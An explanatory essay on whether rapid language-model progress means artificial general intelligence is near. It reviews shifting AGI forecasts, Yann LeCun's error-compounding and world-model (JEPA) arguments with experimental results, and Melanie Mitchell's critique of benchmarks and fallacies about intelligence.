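# Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell on whether progress in language models means AGI is near

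## The fall in AGI forecasts after ChatGPT and the two scientists' objections

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed definition. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI researchers as a group expected something like it around 2060. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have improved fast since then, and many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, two senior AI researchers, have both argued against treating this progress as a reason to move the dates closer. LeCun thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of system for reaching AGI, while Mitchell thinks people are bad at judging how close any system has come to it.

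At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said he expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). LeCun told another Davos audience that training LLMs would never produce human-level intelligence.

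### How a language model learns and writes

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Developers first run the network on an enormous amount of text from books, websites and software code. At each position, they compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a confident wrong guess is penalized heavily. An automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the network's adjustable numbers to lower the penalty. The network learns whatever patterns help it predict the next token, without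 anyone programming in grammar or chemistry.

A language model writes by repeating the same calculation. Software picks one token from the probabilities, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. The network can write a correction later, but it doesn't go back and change a token it has already produced. LeCun starts from this fact when he argues that errors accumulate over long outputs.

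After this training, a network can continue text but is not yet a good assistant. People therefore rate its answers, and developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A further stage uses problems in mathematics and code whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, a program tests each result, and training reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that passed. This stage produced "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

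The checkable-answer method is inefficient. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) points out that a model may reason for hundreds of pages and learn only whether the final answer was right. He cites the researcher Toby Ord's estimate that such training might be a millionth as efficient, per unit of computing, as next-token prediction. The method works despite this inefficiency. A current LLM has learned from the results of its own attempts as well as from human writing, so "a system trained on text" no longer fully describes what LeCun is criticising.

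### The forecasts, and what counted as success

The best-documented shift in forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a Californian group that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider only feasibility, not adoption. The team fitted a curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each person gave, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2060 in the 2022 survey and in 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys. From 2016 to 2022, the date had moved by only one year.

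Thirteen years is a big shift, but the date itself depends heavily on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the year in which they would give a 50% chance, and their answers put the date 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks, and the forecast for when machines could do every job better and more cheaply was 2116, down from 2164. Taken at face value, this means machines would outdo people at every task 69 years before they could outdo them at every job. That makes little sense, and the team could not explain the gap.

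The direction of the change is more certain. Even the slower half's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues and the earlier one on two, but the team found no sign that this had much effect on opinion. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came forward by only one year on average, and 11 moved later. Most of those tasks already had near dates and so had less room to move, but the researchers still changed their minds far more about the overall milestone than about the specific tasks.

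Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, has run two AGI questions for years. The easier one concerns a "weakly general" system. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a single system would have to do what a typical college graduate does easily. Its tests include the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The community's forecast fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, apparently between 2022 and 2023. It is unclear how much of that fall came before ChatGPT, so the whole change shouldn't be attributed to the chatbot. January 2026 has since passed, and by about the middle of that year the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027.

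The harder question asks for a "general" AI system, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists its requirements as passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a human's), robotic abilities and high scores on two sets of test questions, all in one system. A program that could do any office job but could not control a robot would fail. Its median date has swung back and forth:

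| When | Median date for "general" AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| Late February 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| About mid-2026 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Forecast dates for AGI moved later in 2025 for three reasons. Enthusiasts had hoped that training models on checkable mathematics and code would make them better at everything else too. According to Wiblin, it mostly didn't, and the new models were much better at logic and programming but still could not be trusted to book a flight. Much of their improvement also seemed to come from longer thinking time, which costs money on every question. Finally, they did not learn on the job as a new employee does.

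Then, at the end of 2025, programmers found that they could hand whole projects to AI agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) moved his expected date for AGI forward by about a year. He also withdrew part of his earlier concern about cost, because Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had estimated that a successful AI run cost around 3% of what a person would charge for the same software task. As far as Wiblin could tell, getting to these agents took only more data and more reinforcement learning, with no progress on the supposed missing pieces, including the world models that LeCun considers necessary.

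Forecasts from later in 2026 differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Because the 2050 date is conditional on that 80% chance, the experts' medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

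The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is at the other end of the range of forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for coding. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought it likely that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows development.

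Both groups are forecasting roughly the same thing, AI that can do professional desk work, but their dates are about two decades apart. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the expert panel answered six months earlier. The biggest influence on the November forecast was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. But a forecast that depends this heavily on one report can reverse just as quickly. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the November forecasters' own model had implied odds below 4% for such a speed-up.

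People who expect AGI sooner have recently made more accurate forecasts of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd also underestimated progress, forecasting a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; the best score was 94% by September.

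Most of those hits, though, are test scores and company revenue. As Todd says, forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now were right. A score reached three years early shows that forecasters misjudged the test, but it is evidence that AGI will be early only to the extent that the test measures general ability, and Mitchell doubts that it does. An earlier review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compared five groups of experts and found that all had shortened their estimates and none looked especially reliable.

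### LeCun and Mitchell

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, the technology behind every LLM. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and he is also a professor at New York University. Kahn reported that he left partly because Meta had decided to concentrate on LLMs. In January 2026 NYU (2026) highlighted an interview in which he warned that the technology industry was heading for a "dead end".

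LeCun argues that LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, an internal model that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including as a result of its own actions. He wants to build systems that learn world models from video and other data about the physical world, and that use the models' predictions to plan. His design, called JEPA, predicts abstract representations instead of every pixel.

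Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. She has worked on analogy and abstraction since the 1980s, when she and Douglas Hofstadter developed Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles made of letters. Much of her recent research compares how people and AI models infer a general rule from a few examples.

Mitchell argues that people keep expecting human-level AI too soon because they misunderstand what intelligence involves, a mistake she traces to four fallacies. Benchmark scores make the error worse, since a system can do well on a test without having the general ability the test is meant to measure.

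Both scientists set out their views before ChatGPT, so neither was reacting to the fall in forecasts that followed it. Mitchell published *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* in 2021, and LeCun described his research programme in a long paper in mid-2022. LeCun now has a company to promote, as do Amodei and the other executives who say AGI is close, but he held his view well before he had the company, which answers the suspicion that he adopted it for commercial reasons. However, neither he nor Mitchell had then seen agents that finish a day's programming unaided, so their arguments have to be tested against this newer evidence.

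### Three separate claims

Public argument about the two scientists tends to run three claims together:

- LLMs are not generally intelligent now.
- LLMs alone will never be generally intelligent.
- AGI is not near.

A person can accept some of these claims without the others. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Davos audience that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI and that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. He also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. So he accepts that LLMs are not yet AGI and doubts that models built exactly like today's will become AGI, but still thinks AGI may be close. Sam Altman of OpenAI disputes even the first claim, and has said that the field is already beginning to slip past AGI.

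LeCun's distinctive claim is that LLMs alone will never lead to AGI. If he is right, the date of AGI depends on how soon somebody makes another approach work, which could take a short time or a long one. It is unclear whether an LLM trained with extensive reinforcement learning and given software tools still counts as an LLM "alone", and the answer determines which results would prove him wrong. Mitchell questions the inference from impressive performance to general intelligence, and therefore the confidence behind forecasts that AGI is near. She can make this argument without claiming that LLMs will never get there.

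None of the forecasting questions above specifies what kind of system must reach AGI first. AGI could arrive in 2030 through LeCun's world models, and both he and Metaculus would be right. But the forecasters moved their dates largely because of what LLMs had done. If LLMs are a dead end, much of the reason for moving the dates disappears, even if the new dates turn out to be correct.

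## LeCun's case against language models and for world models

LeCun gives two main arguments that LLMs alone will never reach AGI. One is that an LLM's mistakes accumulate as it writes, so long pieces of work almost always go wrong. The other is that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. Both arguments point to real weaknesses, but neither shows that LLMs must fail. His alternative, a system that plans with a world model, works in small experiments but is still fragile.

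### Do mistakes pile up?

In a 2023 post, LeCun called autoregressive language models "doomed". His argument assumes that each token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, whatever came before, and that an answer can never return to that set once it leaves. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.005% of the time.

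Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. The most important is that errors are permanent. If the model repairs 99% of them, only one token in 100,000 introduces a lasting error, and the 10,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. The chance of a correct answer still decays with length, but a hundred times more slowly, and does not fall to 37% until 100,000 tokens.

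Miranda suggests an alternative in which no error is permanent. At each step, a system that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track gets back on with probability r. As the answer gets longer, the chance of being on track approaches r/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that is about 91%. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis and reports no results.

LLMs do repair some errors. They can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, and a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the faulty line. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a paper on LeCun's side of the question, stresses that the model itself cannot roll back an early error, which may spread through the rest of its reasoning. The faulty tokens stay in the text, but the final answer need not depend on them.

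Another reply is that most tokens carry little risk of error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only 5–10% of tokens really depended on distant context, while grammar and nearby words largely settled the rest. If 9% of the tokens in a 10,000-token answer carry all the risk, each with a 0.001 chance of error, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.005% to 41%. That chance still falls exponentially as answers get longer, though more slowly, unless the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does but have not measured it.

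Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the argument experimentally in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They first used LeCun's assumptions to calculate how long a task a model could complete at a given accuracy. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. So the equation that makes long tasks look hopeless also means that a tiny gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. METR found in 2025 that the length of software task that leading models finish half the time had been doubling every seven months. The equation could explain how this happened even if gains on short tests were shrinking.

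Then they gave models a task that needed no planning and no outside knowledge. Each model received a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered directly, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

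The mistakes were not independent either, so if anything, LeCun's formula overestimated these LLMs' accuracy. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Larger models had the same problem.

Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models, which could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it could not write out its reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Reasoning models probably do better because reinforcement learning trains them on their own attempts, including mistakes, whereas human writing rarely shows how to recover from a machine's mistakes.

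Keeping a running total is a narrow test, and even the newest of these models dates from 2025. Since then, agents have begun to finish a day's programming without help. That takes far more than 10,000 tokens, and it would be practically impossible if one token in a thousand caused an error that couldn't be corrected. LeCun identified a real problem, since long tasks fail more often than short ones, but the formula does not limit what LLMs can do.

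### The four-year-old's data

LeCun's other argument compares an LLM with a small child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes. An LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, has processed about the same amount, more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. LeCun concludes that text alone cannot be enough. He was still making the comparison in July 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris audience that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

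But the comparison is a tie in bytes, and bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and ten minutes of staring at a wall would count as more than a gigabyte. Some redundancy is useful, because a system can only learn to predict the hidden part of a scene if the visible part gives clues to it.

People born blind are a harder problem for LeCun. They get almost none of this visual data yet become as intelligent as anyone else, so a mind evidently doesn't need 10^14 bytes through the eyes. It may still need some physical experience, since blind people hear, touch things and move around.

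Current models also train on images and video, so LeCun's case against them depends on his objection to their method rather than on an argument about text alone. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he considers generating the next element of a sequence a dead end for video and robotics too.

His own approach has not matched the child either. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a system of LeCun's design on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, though at low resolution. The system is still far less capable than a four-year-old, so the child's advantage isn't simply more hours of video.

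### Planning by searching for a good outcome

LeCun complains that LLMs "can't predict the consequences of their actions", although it is disputed whether they form some kind of world model internally. The design he proposed instead, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), has a separate component for predicting consequences.

A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s. The world model, P, takes that state and a possible action, a, and predicts the next state. A cost module assigns each predicted state a number, which is high if the outcome is bad. An actor then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

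minimise Σ c(s_t, a_t), where s_(t+1) = P(s_t, a_t)

A robot clearing a table, for example, could reject a movement before trying it because the model predicts a broken glass. It could also search longer when a problem is harder. In 2022 this differed sharply from how LLMs worked, but reasoning models now also spend more computation on harder problems, by writing more before they answer. LeCun also wanted several levels of world model, with the upper levels used for rough long-term plans.

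### How JEPA learns, and how it can fail

Most of the difficulty lies in learning P. A system that predicts every pixel of the next video frame wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts a summary instead. Training repeats four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the available input into a representation, a list of numbers. The input might be a video with some parts masked out.
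2. A second encoder does the same for the target, such as the complete video or the next frame.
3. A predictor takes the first representation and estimates the second. It also receives the position of the missing part or, in a robot, the action taken.
4. The training procedure measures the distance between the estimate and the target's actual representation, and adjusts the networks to reduce it.

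Because the comparison never involves pixels, the encoders can drop whatever is unpredictable. But they can also drop everything, by turning every input into the same list of numbers. Researchers call this collapse, and it leaves the prediction error at zero even though the system has learned nothing.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by updating its two encoders differently. Training directly adjusts only one of them to reduce the error, and the target encoder's settings are a slow running average of that encoder's. This works in practice, though theorists do not fully understand why.

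*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026), which LeCun co-authored, uses a more transparent method. It uses one encoder for both frames and adds a penalty to the prediction error. The method projects a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions, and the penalty measures how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. If every input has the same representation, the values along each direction are identical and the penalty is large. The encoder can therefore lower the sum of the prediction error and the penalty only by giving different inputs different representations.

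### Results on video and robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested what V-JEPA 2 had learned from video by freezing its encoder and training small networks to read answers from its representations. In one test, the system had to predict from kitchen videos which action would begin a second later. Its five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The previous best was 27.6%, from a system built around a language model with 8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. V-JEPA 2 had one billion, and even a version with 300 million scored 32.7%. This is good evidence that predicting video teaches a network things about physical events that aren't readily available from a much larger language model. Accuracy fell when the system had to predict more than a second ahead.

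For the robot tests, the team trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. To act, the system needs a picture of the goal. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to the goal's. It samples again around those, and after ten rounds it carries out a movement, takes a new camera image and plans again.

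The comparison was with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating recorded movements. Both models controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot training data, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
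| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 was clearly better overall, but the individual figures are rough. Oddly, it succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it.

In one laboratory, the team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. These results support LeCun's preference for predicting representations, although Cosmos considered only a tenth as many movements per round.

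The robots needed a good deal of help from the researchers, who tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked and supplied pictures of the intermediate stages for pick-and-place tasks. LeCun's alternative also accumulates errors, because each prediction builds on the last, so its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. To limit this, the system plans only a short way ahead and checks the camera after each movement, much as a coding agent runs tests to catch its errors.

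### Stronger and weaker points of the 2026 models

LeWorldModel, the system with the bell-curve penalty, has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a rival that relies on a large image encoder trained beforehand. It beat DINO-WM at Push-T, a simulated task in which the system pushes a block into a target position, but did worse at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, while a sudden change of colour had no significant effect. This suggested that the model had learned to track the physics and largely ignore appearances.

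Two months later, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, published a test in *stable-worldmodel* that points the other way. They changed one feature of Push-T at a time. In their set-up, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time under normal conditions and 6% when the background had a different colour. An older JEPA model called PLDM fell by the same amount. A JEPA should learn to discard irrelevant details such as background colour. DINO-WM, whose encoder had learned from about 124 million varied images, fell only from 20% to 10%. Broader training may therefore help, though DINO-WM's success rate also had less room to fall.

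In the same experiments, successful and failed plans had similar prediction errors. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October. In its experiments, the largest improvement in prediction brought the smallest gain in planning. Planning was also worse in situations that the training data rarely covered. This is a practical problem for anyone hoping to scale up JEPA, because developers apparently can't treat lower prediction error as a fairly reliable sign of a better model, as LLM developers have been able to do.

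Collapse also remains a problem. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) showed that when little in the picture responds to the robot's actions, an encoder can ignore the moving objects and still do well by predicting the unchanging background. An extra training objective fixed this by making the representations reveal which action the robot had taken. With larger encoders, it restored the missing information but not good planning.

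A mathematical result also supports JEPA. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that training with the bell-curve penalty can recover a world's true hidden variables, such as the positions of objects, up to a simple linear transformation. The proof covers worlds that change by fixed rules plus random noise, and the exact guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a bell curve. Many variables that matter to a robot do not, such as whether a door is open or whether a hand is touching a cup. The guarantee weakens gradually as a world departs slightly from these conditions, but the result falls far short of proving that the method works in a real setting such as a kitchen.

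### AMI Labs so far

LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, runs AMI. In early June, AMI had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times. Nabla has announced an exclusive partnership to build healthcare AI on AMI's world models.

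None of the robot or simulation results above demonstrates an AMI product. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, and LeCun signed this year's JEPA papers as a New York University professor. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* noted that by August AMI had shown no trained model that outsiders could test. LeCun told the BBC in July that the company would keep refining its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. In September Michael Rabbat, a V-JEPA 2 co-author who is now AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was still in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026)).

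FutureSearch gives a 15% chance that an AMI world model will beat the leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028. Its forecaster admits to believing in LLMs, and AMI is a small research company less than a year old, so it could hardly have shown much yet. Still, the $1.03 billion invested in AMI is evidence that investors have confidence in LeCun and only weak evidence about whether JEPA will scale.

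The two approaches may also be combined in one system. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model, a robot controller that combines images, language and movement, and raised its success rate by 7.4% on a standard set of robot tasks. LeBrun has said that world models will complement LLMs, not replace them. His view fits LeCun's claim that LLMs alone are not enough, but it is hard to reconcile with calling them a dead end.

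## Mitchell's case that AI progress is misjudged

Mitchell thinks researchers and the public have overestimated AI since the 1950s, for reasons that still apply.

### A history of overconfidence

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes a repeating cycle of "AI springs", when optimism and funding rise, and "AI winters", when both fall. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s after critical government reports in Britain and the US.

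Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. The programs failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that was missing from the rules. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't prove that the current ones are wrong. Mitchell expected the cycle to continue, but five years later there has been no new AI winter. Forecasters can also underestimate progress, as most of the groups in Todd's comparison recently did.

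### Four fallacies

In the paper, Mitchell attributes overconfidence partly to four mistakes about intelligence. One is to treat success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. People described the chess computer Deep Blue as such a step, and later GPT-3, an early LLM. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

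GPT-3 now looks like a poor example. Deep Blue could only play chess, but GPT-3's successors can write software, discuss medicine and solve hard mathematics problems. LLMs are not narrow in the way a chess program is, though that doesn't prove that the same path leads to AGI.

People also assume, often wrongly, that whatever they find easy must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests long before they could see and move like a one-year-old. People don't notice how much work their brains do when they look around a room. Google DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but charades, which people find easy, was far beyond any AI in 2021.

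Mitchell also listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, which is the paper's clearest mistake. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later, and in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for *The Yale Review*, she accepts that AI can converse on seemingly any topic. Her general point still holds, because AI does brilliantly on some problems and fails on others that look similar or easier, a pattern known as jagged intelligence. But her point doesn't help predict which easy-looking skill machines will acquire next, so it can't show that AGI is far away.

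The third fallacy Mitchell describes concerns the words people use for what AI does. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood something. He suggested calling it "G0034" and checking whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell's modern examples include an IBM executive's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Benchmark names have the same effect. When machines beat people on tests named after reading comprehension, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

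But some words for human abilities may accurately describe a program, though each needs evidence. McDermott considered the programmer guilty only "until proven innocent", and researchers can now look for that proof inside the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses their findings to argue against the view that LLMs rely only on shallow statistics.

The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer with enough processing power and the right software could match it. Mitchell replies that human thought depends on the body and the emotions. She cites evidence that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors. For the same reason, she doubts that brilliance can be separated from common sense, as it is in the philosopher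 Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips.

The argument that intelligence requires a body is the weakest of the four. Evidence about how people think doesn't show that every intelligent system must think that way, and LLMs have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a body. Several AGI forecasts also cover only desk work. If a body is necessary, that is a problem for LeCun too, because his systems learn mostly by watching video.

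### Why a high score can mislead

Mitchell's later work focuses on benchmarks. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS, uses the example of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

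AI systems can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. The simplest case is contamination, where the test questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A system may also find a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. One network judged skin lesions partly by whether the photo contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions.

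Most benchmarks also don't test robustness. When Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, for example that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, several models did far worse.

All these problems weaken a benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. Mitchell thinks most AI benchmarks lack it, because their scores rarely predict how well a system performs in the real world. Exams designed for people have an extra problem, because their designers assumed no candidate had memorised much of the internet.

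These cases show how a score can mislead, but they don't show how misleading any particular score is. For instance, contamination can't easily explain a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind shows a string of letters changing, such as a b c d to a b c e, and asks how i j k l should change. Most people answer i j k m. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell tested whether models could still solve such problems in an unfamiliar alphabet.

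Lewis and Mitchell made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and nine more from symbols. Each problem included its alphabet. Suppose b and u have swapped places, so b follows t. If i j k l changes to i j k m, then q r s t should change to q r s b, not q r s u. Other problems involved removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string, and the harder ones had up to three complications, such as reversing the order. Lewis and Mitchell gave 14 problems each to 263 people, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same types of problem.

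On simple problems, people did well with every kind of alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet changed. The contrast was weaker on complicated problems, where people and models both did badly even with the normal alphabet. The models could follow the new alphabets at a basic level, since they could usually name the letter before or after a given one.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' trouble might be with counting rather than analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find each letter's position, it did about as well as people. This is a strong reply, because needing a tool to count is a different weakness from being unable to see an analogy. The three models are also now old, and none was a reasoning model, so the experiment is weak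 evidence about what current systems can do.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best program in a 2024 competition scored about 54%. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a different set of 100 puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

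In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues investigated how such models get their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the finished grid and the rule in words. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, another rule that fitted the examples, or wrong.

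The models received the puzzles either as images or in the usual text form, where a number from 0 to 9 stands for each colour. The human results came from an earlier study that used only images.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right grid only by luck, since the numbers are arbitrary labels for colours.

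| | Correct grid, text | Intended rule when the text grid was correct | Correct grid, images | Intended rule, all image puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 6% | 24% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not known |

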